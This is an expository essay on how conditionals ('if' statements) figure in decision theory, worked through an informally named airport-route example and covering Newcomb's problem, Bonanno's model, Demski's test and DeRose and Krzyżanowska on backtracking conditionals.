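# Choosing by conditionals that nothing settles: the airport-route problem

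## What is the airport-route problem?

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when she is unsure what her options will lead to. In most versions, she works out what would follow from each option, puts a value on it, and takes the option with the best result. To do this she relies on conditionals, statements of the form "if A, then C", where A is the antecedent and C the consequent. Because she takes only one option, many of these conditionals have antecedents that never come true. Selten and Leopold (1982), in *Subjunctive Conditionals in Decision and Game Theory*, observed that a rational decision maker never makes the non-optimal choice, yet she often has to examine the situation it would produce to find out that it is non-optimal.

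Usually this does no harm. Skyrms (1998), in *Subjunctive Conditionals and Revealed Preference*, held that such conditionals are fundamental to rational decision but need explicit analysis only when they cause problems. The airport-route problem is a small example of when they do. The name is informal, and decision theorists have no standard problem called this.

A driver has a flight to catch and can take either the highway or the local road. If the highway is clear, it gets her to the airport early, which is worth 10 to her. The local road gets her there just in time, which is worth 5. Missing the flight is worth 0.

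| | Highway clear | Highway jammed |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highway | arrives early (10) | misses the flight (0) |
| Take the local road | arrives just in time (5) | arrives just in time (5) |

The highway is clear this morning, but the driver accepts the conditionals "if I take the highway, I will miss the flight" and "if I take the local road, I will catch it". She takes the local road, catches the flight, and loses 5 units of value without noticing.

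Her arithmetic is correct, since 5 is more than 0. Nothing that happens later proves her wrong either, because the local road was as she expected and she never took the highway. But if she never takes the highway, what makes "if I take the highway, I will miss the flight" true or false? The highway was clear, which makes the conditional false on one reading of "if" but not on another. In some versions of the case, no similar answer is available.

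### Three readings of "if"

The "if" of elementary logic is the material conditional, where "if A, then C" is false only when A is true and C is false. Bonanno (2020) applies it to choices in *The material conditional is sufficient to model deliberation*, where "if I take action a, the outcome will be x" amounts to "either I don't take action a, or the outcome will be x". On this reading, the driver's conditional about the highway is true because she doesn't take the highway, and so is "if I take the highway, I will arrive early". Logicians call a conditional vacuously true when it is true only because its antecedent is false (or impossible).

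The philosopher Nelson Goodman made the same observation in the 1950s about a piece of butter that was eaten without ever being heated. Because the butter was never heated, "if that butter had been heated to 150°F, it would have melted" and "if it had been heated to 150°F, it would not have melted" are both true as material conditionals. People clearly mean something else when they say such things. Anna Salamon quotes the passage in *Decision theory* (2009), a post about what agents calculate when they imagine what "would" happen if they took actions they won't take.

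What else they might mean depends on the kind of supposition. The standard contrast, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) takes from Ernest Adams, is a pair of sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy:

- If Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy, another person did.
- If Oswald hadn't shot Kennedy, another person would have.

The sentence with "didn't" is an indicative conditional. To judge it, we suppose that Oswald was in fact innocent and keep everything else we know, including that somebody shot Kennedy. On that supposition, it is true. The sentence with "hadn't" is a counterfactual. Here we imagine history going differently at that point. If Oswald acted alone, and as far as anyone knows he did, Kennedy would have lived, so the sentence is false.

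The airport case has a similar pair of conditionals. Suppose a friend at the gate sees the driver run up at the last minute and doesn't know which way she came. The friend can reasonably accept "if she took the highway, something held her up", because a driver on a clear highway would have been early. Someone who knows that the highway was clear will also accept "if she had taken the highway, she would have been early". Both are reasonable, but the friend holds the arrival time fixed and supposes different traffic, while someone assessing the counterfactual holds the traffic fixed and supposes a different arrival time.

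Philosophers often write the counterfactual as A □→ C. Despite the name "counterfactual", the antecedent need not be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a doctor, who can say "if Jones had ingested arsenic, he would have shown exactly these symptoms" to argue that Jones did ingest it. This matters for choice because an agent has to consider "if I were to take the highway" while she can still take it.

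*Special-science counterfactuals* (List 2022) sets out the standard account, on which A □→ C is true if C holds in all the nearest possible worlds (those most like the actual world) where A holds. For the driver, the morning in these worlds is the same as in the actual world except that she turns onto the highway. The highway is clear and she arrives early, so "if I were to take the highway, I would miss the flight" is false.

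The account depends heavily on what "nearest" means. Goodman's example was a match that nobody strikes. When we say "If I had struck it, it would have lit", we take for granted that there was oxygen, that the match was dry, and so on, with no obvious end to the list. We can't take every fact for granted, since one of the facts is that the match did not light. Goodman proposed keeping only the facts that are "cotenable" with striking the match, but then saw that the natural definition of cotenable (the facts that would still hold if the match were struck) is circular, because it uses another counterfactual. Most theorists now rely partly on the context of the conversation to select the facts. The selection is easy in the plain airport case, where we keep the traffic and drop the time of arrival, but it gets harder in other cases.

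There is no agreement on which of the three conditionals a deliberating agent needs. Allan Gibbard and William Harper, two founders of causal decision theory, took it for granted that she needs counterfactuals, and Karolina Krzyżanowska, in *Deliberationally useless conditionals* (2020), calls this a widespread assumption. Keith DeRose argues for indicatives. Bonanno defends the material conditional, provided that the agent, while deliberating, regards every available action as one she might really take. This condition matters because if the driver seriously considers some possible worlds in which she takes the highway, believing the material conditional means believing that she misses the flight in all of them, which is a substantive and mistaken belief about traffic. If she has already ruled those worlds out, she can believe the conditional without having any view about traffic.

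### Three ways to be "undetermined"

The driver never takes the highway, so it is natural to call the highway conditional undetermined. That word can refer to three different faults, each with its own version of the case.

**The conditional is true only because its antecedent is false.** Suppose the driver knows that she always takes the local road and is certain she will do so today. From that certainty she correctly infers, by elementary logic, "if I take the highway, I will miss the flight", and she gives this as her reason for avoiding the highway. The highway is definitely clear, and the counterfactual is false. Her conditional has no bearing on the road, and her choice keeps true the conditional she used as her reason for it. Writers on agents that reason by formal proof call this a spurious counterfactual. *Spurious Counterfactuals* (2022), on the forum LessWrong, gives the example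 of an agent that knows it goes left, from which it follows by classical logic that if it went right it would get −10.

In this version, a gate at the highway entrance sends each arriving car into either an express lane, which gets the driver to the airport early, or a slow lane, which makes her miss her flight. A truly random device picks the lane with even odds, and it fires only when a car arrives. The driver takes the local road, so the device never fires for her. If she had taken the highway, she could have got either lane, as far as the traffic, the gate's wiring and the laws of nature determine. It is hard to see what else could decide which lane she would have got, though some philosophers hold that one of the answers must still be true.

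An agent can sometimes choose without the missing fact. In an exercise in Wolfgang Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, someone offers you either £10 for sure or a coin flip that pays £20 on heads and nothing on tails, and doesn't flip the coin if you take the £10. Schwarz remarks that it is hard to find suitable states of the world for such a case. "The coin lands heads" doesn't work as a state because the coin may never be flipped. You can instead weight each outcome by its probability on the supposition that you gamble, which gives 0.5 × 20 + 0.5 × 0 = 10, the same as the sure thing. By the same method, taking the highway in the gate case is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, which ties with the local road. The driver's mistake in this version is to accept outright that she will miss the flight, when she is only entitled to give it a probability of one half.

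In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Jessica Taylor describes a much more sweeping position, "counterfactual nonrealism", which holds that there is never a fact about what would have happened had the agent acted differently. On that view, there is no such fact in the plain case, with its clear highway, just as there is none in the gate case. Taylor had held the view but was moving away from it when writing the post.

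**A fact settles the counterfactual, but nothing the agent observes will test it.** In the last version, the highway is clear every morning, and sensors in the road record this. The driver met a bad jam there years ago, has not used it since, and never looks at a traffic report. The counterfactual "if I were to take the highway, I would miss the flight" is false. But she will not learn this from experience, because each morning she takes the local road and arrives just in time, as she expected. She could easily get the evidence she lacks from a traffic map, or by driving the highway on a day when she has no flight, whereas no map would reveal which lane the random gate would have chosen.

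The first version of the case, with a clear highway and no gate, does not explain how the driver arrived at her conditional. She may have confused two kinds of "if", or she may have an old belief that she never checks. Either way, there was a fact about the road that she could have checked. She should have looked for what can be called a "backed conditional", one whose truth or probability rests on facts that do not depend on whether its antecedent is true. A commenter on Taylor's post makes nearly the same distinction, reserving "real counterfactual" for a conditional that can be true or false whether or not its condition is met.

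### Expected utility and conditional probability

Few drivers are certain about traffic, and decision theory replaces outright acceptance with degrees of belief, or credences, between 0 and 1. The expected utility of an option is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. If the driver's credence that the highway is clear is p, the highway is worth 10 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 10p, and the local road is worth 5 regardless. She should take the highway whenever p is above one half. Richard Bradley does a similar calculation in *Decision Problems* for someone who can catch a bus, worth 3 in light traffic and 0 in heavy traffic, or walk, worth 1 either way. At even odds the bus is worth 1.5, so it is the better option. Walking is better if the probability of heavy traffic is above two thirds.

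These calculations use the same probability for the traffic whichever option the agent is considering, which is a mistake when the choice affects the probabilities. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a student who decides not to study because not studying is more fun whether or not she passes. She ignores the fact that studying changes her chance of passing. To take this into account, the calculation should use conditional credences. Cr(C | A), the credence in C given A, is Cr(A and C) divided by Cr(A), provided Cr(A) is above zero. If the student's credence in passing is 0.9 given that she studies and 0.2 given that she doesn't, then on the textbook's values studying has an expected utility of 0.1 and not studying has one of −0.6.

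A conditional credence is different from a credence in a material conditional, and their values can differ greatly. Suppose the driver is 90 per cent confident that the highway is clear and only 5 per cent confident that she will take it, and regards the two as independent. The material conditional "if I take the highway, I will miss the flight" is false only if she takes the highway and it is clear, which has probability 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.045. So her credence in the material conditional ought to be 0.955, while her credence in missing the flight given that she takes the highway is 0.1. If she used 0.955 in her calculation instead of 0.1, she would avoid a road she thinks is probably clear.

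### Three decision theories and Newcomb's problem

Evidential decision theory (EDT) rates an option by how good the outcomes are expected to be given the news that one takes it. It uses ordinary conditional credences:

EU(A) = U(O₁) × Cr(O₁ | A) + … + U(Oₙ) × Cr(Oₙ | A)

where O₁ to Oₙ are the possible outcomes and U is their value to the agent.

Causal decision theory (CDT) rates an option by the outcomes it would bring about, holding fixed whatever the option cannot affect. One common version uses the same formula, but with the credence in each outcome O on the counterfactual supposition that one takes option A. Schwarz's textbook writes this credence as Cr(O // A). It cannot be calculated by a simple formula from the credences in A and O alone, because it also depends on the laws of nature and on particular facts about the situation.

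The two theories disagree about a puzzle that the physicist William Newcomb invented in 1960 and the philosopher Robert Nozick published in 1969. You face a transparent box with £1,000 in it and a closed blue box, and you may take the blue box alone or both boxes. Last night a demon scanned your brain and predicted your choice. She put £1,000,000 in the blue box if she predicted that you would take only that box, and left it empty if she predicted that you would take both. Her predictions have almost always been right. Suppose you are 95 per cent confident that she is right this time.

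Under EDT, taking the blue box alone is worth 0.95 × £1,000,000 = £950,000, and taking both is worth 0.05 × £1,001,000 + 0.95 × £1,000 = £51,000. So EDT favours taking the single box. Under CDT, the contents of the blue box are already fixed, so the probability q that it holds the million is the same for either choice. Taking one box is worth £1,000,000q and taking both is worth £1,000,000q + £1,000, so CDT favours taking both by £1,000 whatever q is.

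The disagreement is about which conditional to act on. The indicative "If I take both boxes, the blue box is empty" is very probable, but "If I were to take both boxes, the blue box would be empty" is exactly as probable as it is that the blue box is empty now.

Philosophers have disagreed about this for over fifty years. Those who favour taking one box point out that people who did so nearly always left with a million, while most of those who took both left with a thousand. Those who favour taking both ask you to imagine a friend who has seen inside the blue box and wants you to do well. They argue that she would tell you to take both boxes, whatever she saw. They also reply that people who fly business class are richer than people who fly economy, but nobody gets rich by switching to business class. On this view, the one-boxers did better because they were lucky in what the demon had set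 before them.

Functional decision theory (FDT), which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares proposed, rates an option by what would follow if your decision algorithm had that output, wherever the algorithm is run. If the demon made her prediction by working through your algorithm, a different output would mean a different prediction as well as a different choice, so FDT favours taking one box. Salamon's post, which discusses a forerunner of the theory, shows the difference on a causal diagram of Newcomb's problem. To compute what "would" happen, one sets a point on the diagram by hand, ignores its causes, and follows the arrows. Setting the agent's action leaves the prediction unchanged, while setting the algorithm's output changes both the action and the prediction.

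Part of the background to FDT is work on artificial agents. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2015) argued that two standard formulations of decision theory cannot describe an ideal procedure for such agents to approximate. They recommended research on "logical counterfactuals", which are claims about what would follow if a fixed computation gave a result it does not give. In a commentary on FDT, Schwarz objects that the theory requires the agent to suppose a mathematical falsehood, and that Yudkowsky and Soares do not explain how to compute what follows from one.

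The theories still agree about the driver, because nobody has predicted her route, the traffic does not depend on it, and her choosing the highway is no evidence of a jam. If her credence that the highway is clear is 0.9, EDT, CDT and FDT all value the highway at 9 and the local road at 5. If she instead treats it as certain that taking the highway means missing her flight, all three value the highway at 0 and favor the local road.

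## How can a conditional be true and still give no reason to act?

The highway is clear, so the driver can catch her flight by either route. Suppose she holds one of two pairs of beliefs and acts on it. The cautious pair is "if I take the highway, I will miss the flight" and "if I take the local road, I will catch it". The reverse pair is "if I take the highway, I will catch the flight" and "if I take the local road, I will miss it". If each "if" is a material conditional, the four beliefs come out like this:

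| | She takes the local road and catches the flight | She takes the highway and catches the flight |
|---|---|---|
| Highway → miss | true (antecedent false) | false |
| Local road → catch | true | true (antecedent false) |
| Highway → catch | true (antecedent false) | true |
| Local road → miss | false | true (antecedent false) |

She takes the local road if she holds the cautious pair of beliefs and the highway if she holds the reverse pair. Each pair leads to the choice that confirms it, so both beliefs come out true either way. If she checked that evening whether her beliefs were true, she would find no mistake in either case, although the highway was worth 10 to her and the local road only 5.

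The reverse pair could at least turn out false. If the highway were jammed, she would follow the pair onto it and miss the flight, so "highway → catch" would be false. The cautious pair can't fail this way, because she would take the local road, which gets her there whatever the highway is like. She therefore learns nothing about the highway when the cautious pair comes true.

Suppose she takes a third option, staying in bed and missing the flight. "If I take the highway, I will die in a crash" is then true, and so is the same statement about the local road, because she takes neither. Missing a flight is better than dying in a crash, so these true conditionals lead to the absurd result that staying in bed is her best option. The same reasoning supports any choice she could make, because every conditional about the options she rejects is true, including those that predict terrible outcomes.

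The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Indicative Conditionals* (2001) has a similar case from the philosopher David Lewis. Someone says "You won't eat those and live" about some wholesome mushrooms, and the listener leaves them alone. The warning is true because the listener obeyed it. Paul Grice, who defended the material reading of "if", would call such a remark true but misleading. The entry replies that the problem arises in what people believe, before anyone speaks. Someone who is sure you won't eat the mushrooms can reasonably reject "if you eat them, you will die". The driver isn't talking to anyone, so Grice's defence does little to solve her problem.

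Degrees of belief don't help either. The driver who thought the highway was probably clear still had a credence of 0.955 in the material conditional "highway → miss". By the same method, her credence in "highway → early" is 1 − 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.995. She is nearly certain of both conditionals, even though their outcomes are incompatible, mostly because she doubts she will take the highway.

There is still a good argument for the material reading. Suppose a bag holds two balls, x and y, and you know only that at least one is red. That is enough to conclude "if x isn't red, y is", even though you have ruled out only one combination of colours and don't know whether x is red. The driver could come to believe "either I don't take the highway, or I miss the flight" in the same way, by ruling out the combination of taking the highway and catching the flight. This would give her a reason to avoid the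 highway. But she could also believe it just because she has ruled out taking the highway. The truth table would be the same, but the belief would give her no reason to avoid the highway.

Philosophers still argue about whether the English "if" is the material conditional. Timothy Williamson holds that this account best explains how people use and evaluate indicative conditionals. In *Williamson's Abductive Case for the Material Conditional Account*, van Rooij, Krzyżanowska and Douven (2023) answer that he overlooks other explanations, some at least as good. The driver's difficulty doesn't depend on who is right. If Williamson is right, she has spoken a true English sentence, but it doesn't help her choose a route.

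### What Goodman asked for

On the material reading, opposite conditionals about the driver's highway are both true, as they are for Goodman's unheated butter. Goodman concluded that a theory of counterfactuals must define the circumstances in which one counterfactual holds while the conditional with the opposite consequent fails, which the material conditional cannot do.

Salamon's post *Decision theory* applies the same demand to choice. It meets the demand with the kind of causal diagram it uses for Newcomb's problem, which comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. For the driver, you would keep the traffic as it is, set the route to "highway", and work out when she arrives. The answer is "early", which excludes "too late". But someone has to draw the right diagram first, and Salamon admits to skipping over how to work out from an English sentence which variables to set.

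### Bonanno's defence of the material conditional

Bonanno thinks an agent can manage with something much simpler. His model describes each possible world by its environment (the facts outside the agent's control), the action she takes and the outcome. A function R gives the outcome for any action in any environment, so R(highway, clear) is an early arrival. The driver has four possible worlds:

| World | Highway | Action | Outcome | Utility |
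|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁ | clear | highway | early | 10 |
| w₂ | clear | local road | just in time | 5 |
| w₃ | jammed | highway | misses the flight | 0 |
| w₄ | jammed | local road | just in time | 5 |

At any moment she considers some of these worlds possible, and she believes whatever is true in all of them. Bonanno requires her to be open-minded about her own choice, meaning that for every available action she considers possible at least one world in which she takes it. He also requires independence, meaning that if she thinks she might take one action in a given environment, she must think she might take any of the others in that environment. This prevents her from believing that her choice affects the traffic, or that the traffic determines her choice.

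Suppose she wrongly believes that the highway is jammed, so she considers only w₃ and w₄ possible. "If I take the highway, I will miss the flight" is true in both. It is vacuously true in w₄, but in w₃ she takes the highway and misses the flight. To believe the conditional, she had to rule out w₁.

She also can't believe "if I take the highway, I will catch the flight", which is false in w₃. More generally, nobody who meets the open-mindedness condition can believe both this conditional and its opposite, "if I take the highway, I will miss the flight". To believe both, she would have to catch and miss the flight in every world she considers where she takes the highway. That is impossible, so she could consider no such worlds, but the condition requires at least one. In this limited way the model gives Goodman what he wanted, because a deliberating agent cannot believe both conditionals even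 though both may be true.

For simple cases, Bonanno counts an agent as rational if she believes that her action leads to one outcome and the alternative to another, and she likes the first outcome at least as much as the second. Her beliefs needn't be true. His example is Bob, who wants a hot shower in an Italian hotel and finds one unlabelled tap and one with the letter "c". Bob thinks the "c" means "cold", but it stands for *caldo*, "hot". He turns the unlabelled tap and gets cold water, but his choice is still rational by this definition.

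By this standard, the driver is rational too, because she believes that the local road will bring her 5 and the highway 0, and she takes the local road. She is wrong about the traffic, but checking "highway → miss" would never expose her mistake, because that conditional is true in the actual world, w₂. Bob discovers his mistake because it was about the tap he turned. In a footnote, Bonanno considers a luckier Bob, who gets the hot water he expected and goes on believing that the other tap would have run cold, though it might have been hot too and he would never know.

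If the agent is unsure of the environment, the model has several definitions of rational choice. The least demanding requires only that she not believe some other action is better in every environment she considers possible. If she doesn't know the traffic and has no probabilities for it, this permits either route, since the highway is better when it is clear and the local road is better when the highway is jammed. If she has probabilities, she must maximise expected utility, using the same traffic probabilities whichever route she is considering. With a 0.9 probability that the highway is clear, the expected utility is 9 for the highway and 5 for the local road.

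In the model, she has no probability for "I will take the highway", so she has none for the material conditional either, and the misleading values of 0.955 and 0.995 never arise. She still has a probability of missing the flight if she takes the highway, which is 0.1.

The independence condition is more controversial. In Newcomb's problem, it rules out the belief "if I take both boxes, the blue box will be empty". Bonanno defends it with a variant of a case by the philosopher Andy Egan. Paul would like to press a button that kills all psychopaths, and is confident that he isn't one. A friend tells him about a study in which every psychopath was equally confident of not being one, while many other people were not. If Paul treats his confidence as evidence that he is a psychopath, he may worry and decide not to press. The friend then adds that every psychopath in the study pressed the button.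 Now Paul's decision not to press is evidence that he isn't a psychopath, so he should press it after all.

Bonanno takes this circle as a strong hint that agents shouldn't treat their own beliefs or choices as evidence while deliberating. The case shows that doing so can keep someone from reaching a decision, but it seems too contrived to settle Newcomb's problem, where the evidence doesn't start favoring a different option each time the agent changes her mind.

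### After the driver has decided

Once the driver has decided on the local road, she knows what she will do. Bonanno represents this by removing every world in which she does something else. She had considered w₃ and w₄ possible, but only w₄ is left. In w₄ she doesn't take the highway, so she believes "highway → miss", "highway → early" and every other material conditional that begins with her taking the highway. She has learned nothing new about the traffic, but "highway → miss", which expressed an opinion about the road before she decided, now follows from her plans.

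Bonanno accepts this. He says that after the choice, "if I were to take the highway, I would miss the flight" can't be a material conditional. He counts the sentence as true if she believed the material conditional "highway → miss" before choosing, and he doesn't adopt the nearest-worlds account. On his view, "if I take", "if I were to take" and "if I had taken" can all express the same belief at different times.

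This preserves her reasons, but the drawback is that Bonanno's rule makes her counterfactual true because she used to believe its indicative version. The highway is clear, so the counterfactual is false on the nearest-worlds account.

The proposal also depends heavily on her being open-minded at the start. Suppose the driver who always takes the local road is certain from the start that she will take it today. No world she considers possible has her on the highway, so the formula for the highway's expected utility has no terms to add up. Bonanno would say that she isn't deliberating. He cites several philosophers, including Isaac Levi, who hold that nobody can reason towards a choice while already knowing what it will be. Levi's slogan was "deliberation crowds out prediction".

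The restriction applies only to the choice she is making now. On Monday she may be sure that she will take the local road on Tuesday, much as people are sure that they won't jump out of a window tomorrow. At the junction on Tuesday, she has to put that prediction aside.

This is sensible advice, but the material conditional doesn't make anyone follow it. People drive out of habit, and a formal reasoner may prove what it will do before doing it. In *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, Taylor calls an agent's material conditionals "ephemeral" because they are informative only while the agent is unsure of its action. An outsider who can already work out what the agent will do finds them vacuous from the start, which makes it hard for one agent to judge another's choice. For example, a friend who knows the driver's habits can't use the conditionals to tell her whether she chose well.

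Game theorists have encountered the same weakness. Aumann (1998), in *On the Centipede Game*, compares two standards for a rational player. "Material rationality" requires that, for each of the player's turns, if play reaches that turn, the player chooses rationally there. This is a material conditional, so turns that play never reaches satisfy it automatically. "Substantive rationality" requires a rational choice even at turns the player knows play won't reach.

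The difference affects what theorists can prove. Such games are usually solved by backward induction, which starts with the last move and works back to the first. If it is common knowledge that the players are substantively rational, they reach the outcome that backward induction predicts. Common knowledge of material rationality doesn't guarantee this in general, but Aumann showed that it does in one famous game. Ann and Bob take turns to stop or continue. If Ann stops at once, she gets 2 and Bob gets 1. If Bob stops at the next turn, Ann gets 1 and he gets 4. If Ann stops at the turn after that, she gets 4 and he gets 3, and so on. Suppose that play could get no further than Ann's second turn. Bob would know on his turn that if he continued, Ann would stop and he would get 3. Because he could get 4 by stopping, a rational Bob would stop, and play would never reach Ann's second turn. The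 same argument shows that no turn after the first can be the last one play could reach, so Ann stops immediately.

The proof assumes nothing about how anyone would play at unreached turns. But Bob, who continues, still has to compare continuing with stopping. He needs to know that stopping would have brought him 4, and he relies on the payoffs in the game's rules for that.

### Demski's test

The driver's conditional must be able to be false even when she stays off the highway. In a comment on *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals*, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski uses this as the test for a "real counterfactual", which "can be true or false independently of whether its condition is met".

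His example is counterfactual mugging, a puzzle in which Omega, a reliable predictor, tosses a coin. On tails it asks you for money. On heads it gives you money only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. The coin has landed heads, and you are waiting to see whether Omega pays. If you believe in real counterfactuals, you think there is a fact about what you would have done on tails; otherwise, you think there is only a fact about how Omega works out its answer, and no correct way for it to do so.

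Demski applies the test to three ways of writing "if tails, I pay". The material conditional fails because it is true of everyone once the coin lands heads, including people who would never pay. The conditional probability of paying given tails also fails, because it is undefined once tails is ruled out. The third way uses a function A that describes what you do in response to each observation. "A(tails) = pay" passes because it is true of some people and false of others even after the coin lands heads. Demski concludes that anyone who describes an agent by such a function has already accepted some real counterfactuals. Taylor answers that a program's output for a given input is an ordinary logical fact, and that the post's objection was only to suppositions that contradict such facts.

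Bonanno's R is a function of the same kind. R(highway, clear) is an early arrival even if the driver never uses the highway. Every world in the model gets its outcome from R, so there is no world in which she takes a clear highway and misses the flight. Ruling out w₁ therefore amounts to an opinion about the traffic. One of Bonanno's reviewers remarked that a decision table can be read as a list of counterfactuals. The material conditional is enough in his model because R already specifies what would happen under the options she doesn't take.

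Bonanno's rule for "would" also passes Demski's test, at least as Demski words it. Under the rule, whether "if I were to take the highway, I would miss the flight" is true depends on what the driver believed before she chose, not on which road she takes. But she might have got that belief from an unfounded rumour. The conditional gives her a good reason to avoid the highway only if it could be false while she is on the local road, and only if the traffic makes it true or false.

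## Why can a well-supported prediction be bad advice?

A conditional about the driver can rest on good evidence and still mislead her. The best-known example comes from Allan Gibbard's 1981 paper on the meaning of "if".

In *Gibbard and Jackson on the probability of conditionals*, Schwarz quotes a story from Gibbard in which Sly Pete and Mr Stone are playing poker on a Mississippi riverboat. Pete has to call, so that both players show their hands, or fold and give up the round. Gibbard's henchman Zack sees Stone's hand, which is quite good, and signals its contents to Pete. Another henchman, Jack, sees both hands and knows that Stone's is better. The onlookers then have to leave. A few minutes later, Gibbard gets a note from Zack, "If Pete called, he won", and one from Jack, "If Pete called, he lost". He trusts both men but can't tell who wrote which note, and he concludes that Pete folded.

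Neither henchman has made a mistake. Zack hasn't seen Pete's cards, but he knows that Pete knows Stone's hand and wants to win, and such a player would call only with the better hand. Jack compared the two hands. Both notes would still be reasonable if Jack, like Zack, could be wrong. In *Deliberationally useless conditionals*, Krzyżanowska uses such a case to answer the objection that Jack's evidence is so much stronger that only his note deserves belief. In this version, Jack sees only that Stone has something like four of a kind, and works out that Pete has less than a 5 per cent chance of beating it.

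Suppose instead that Pete hasn't chosen yet and overhears both predictions in the future tense. If he acts on "if Pete calls, he will win", he calls and loses, whereas acting on "if Pete calls, he will lose" leads him to fold, correctly. Zack based his prediction on the assumption that Pete will choose well, so Pete can't use it to decide whether to call.

A card game that Bonanno adapts from DeRose is a simpler example. Pete and Gus each draw a card from a pack of three, numbered 1 to 3. Pete can quit and keep the $1,000 he has already won (worth 5 to him), or play. If he plays, the higher card wins, and he either doubles his money (worth 10) or loses it all (worth 0). Pete has the 1 and Gus has the 2. Zack sees only Gus's card, so he knows that Pete has either the 1 or the 3. He is also sure that Pete is rational, so he concludes that Pete either has the 1 and quits or has the 3 and plays.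 "If Pete plays, he will win" is true in both cases. Zack believes it because he has ruled out the case where Pete has the 1 and plays, but that is what would happen if Pete took the prediction as advice.

### The airport version

The driver can be in the same position. This time, roadworks make the highway slower than the local road, although it is still more pleasant to drive. The local road is tiring but quick enough no matter when she leaves.

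| | She left early | She left late |
|---|---|---|
| Take the highway | catches the flight, pleasant drive (10) | misses the flight (0) |
| Take the local road | catches the flight, tiring drive (5) | catches the flight, tiring drive (5) |

A traveller takes the highway to the airport only when she has left early, and in all the years her neighbour has known her, she has never missed a flight after taking it. Today she left late. The neighbour, who knows her habit but didn't see her go, says "if she takes the highway, she will make it". A colleague who saw her leave says "if she takes the highway, she will miss her flight". If the neighbour's prediction persuades her to take the highway, she will miss the flight.

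The neighbour's prediction assumes that she will keep to her habit today. Since she left late, taking the highway would break that habit and remove the prediction's support, so the prediction is not a backed conditional. The colleague's prediction rests on the roadworks and the time she left, which are the same whichever road she takes.

A puzzle that Schwarz describes, due to Frank Jackson, makes it doubtful that she can treat the two predictions as conflicting evidence about one fact and go with the better supported one. Suppose two fair coins are tossed, and consider the conditional "if the first coin landed heads, the coins match". Someone who learns only that the coins match will accept it, while someone who learns only that the second coin landed tails will reject it. Now suppose that the conditional is a single proposition, with a probability above 0.8 given the first piece of information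 and below 0.2 given the second. Each piece of information has a probability of one half, so the chance that the coins match and the conditional is false is below 0.1, and so is the chance that the second coin landed tails and the conditional is true. Together, these two cases cover every way for both coins to land tails, so the probability of two tails must be below 0.2, which contradicts its actual value of 0.25.

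Schwarz concludes that we can't trust our intuitions about whether evidence supports a conditional. But the conditional credences are consistent. Given that the first coin landed heads, the chance of a match is 1 for someone who knows that the coins match and 0 for someone who knows that the second landed tails. Likewise, the neighbour and the colleague are each right given what they know. Someone who trusts them both can conclude that the driver will take the local road, just as Gibbard concluded that Pete folded. That is a good prediction, but it doesn't give the driver a reason to choose the local road, and she needs the colleague's information for that.

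### DeRose on backtracking

DeRose thinks that people are right to deliberate with indicative conditionals. For example, "If the house is not painted, it will soon look quite shabby" is a good reason to paint the house. He puts "if the house were not to be painted, it would soon look quite shabby" in the same semantic family, although it looks like a counterfactual. Part of his evidence is that it is hard to accept a conditional in one form while denying it in the other. It sounds contradictory to say that Eve will sin if they put her in a certain situation but wouldn't sin if they were to put her in it, whereas the two sentences about Oswald don't sound contradictory together.

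The example shows that "will" and "were to" conditionals about the future belong together, but both could belong with the counterfactuals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says some philosophers classify them that way because "will" turns so easily into "would". For example, someone warns you that you will get hurt if you go into a building. You stay out, and the roof collapses. The person who warned you can then say "if you had gone in you would have got hurt".

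DeRose argues that some indicatives make bad advice because they rest on backtracking, which means reasoning from a supposed choice back to what must have been the case earlier for it to be made. Such conditionals are useless to someone deciding what to do. One of his examples, quoted at length in a reply called *Discussion*, is Sophie, who is choosing between a seminary and the army. She learns that choosing the seminary would be strong evidence that she has a genetic condition that almost always kills people before they are 40. She can therefore accept "if I go to seminary, I will die before the age of 40" by supposing that she chooses the seminary, reasoning back to the condition, and then reasoning forward to an early death. But her choice of career won't change whether she has the condition.

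By the same test, the neighbour's prediction is useless to the driver. The neighbour supposes that the driver takes the highway, then reasons back to an early departure and forward to an arrival in good time, whereas the colleague reasons only forward.

### Krzyżanowska's objections

Krzyżanowska agrees with DeRose that indicative conditionals can guide choice, but argues that backtracking conditionals can still be useful and that other conditionals can be useless too.

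To show that it isn't enough, she uses "deontic" conditionals, which say what someone should do to get what they want, such as "if Malcolm wants to have a well-paid job, he should study law". A speaker could reach this advice by imagining Malcolm in a well-paid job and working back to the degree that would get him there. The advice is good, and it depends on reasoning back in time. This seems a weak objection to DeRose, who could say that backtracking is a problem only when it goes from an action to its cause, as Sophie's does. Malcolm's adviser works back from a goal to an action.

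Krzyżanowska also denies that useful conditionals must describe causes. "If you get a Golden Retriever, it will be a friendly dog" helps a family choosing a pet, although buying the dog doesn't make it friendly. The inference works because the breed is friendly. A causal decision theorist can accept this advice too, since buying the dog does cause the family to have a friendly one.

Krzyżanowska's example of a useless conditional without backtracking is about Felix, who has found a strange purple suede jacket in a thrift shop. His friend Felicity doubts that he has the confidence to wear it, but then thinks she sees him in it and says, "if Felix wears that jacket, he will be able to wear just about anything". She actually saw someone else, and Felix is still building his confidence in small steps. If he overheard her and put the jacket on, it wouldn't give him the confidence he lacks. Krzyżanowska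 says there is no backtracking here because being comfortable in extravagant clothes is a disposition, and doesn't cause his ability to wear this jacket. That is debatable, because Felicity seems to reason from his wearing the jacket to a confidence he must already have had, much like reasoning from Sophie's choice to her gene.

### The inferential account

Krzyżanowska's own explanation starts from the idea that a conditional expresses an inference. Iacona and Crupi call this view inferentialism and describe it as the view that a conditional holds when its antecedent gives a reason to accept its consequent. One argument for it is that a high conditional probability doesn't seem to be enough for a conditional to hold. Tom will never learn to levitate, whatever he does, so it is practically certain that he won't levitate given that he doesn't practise headstands. Yet most people would reject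 "if Tom does not practise headstands every day, he will never learn to levitate", because it suggests that headstands would help.

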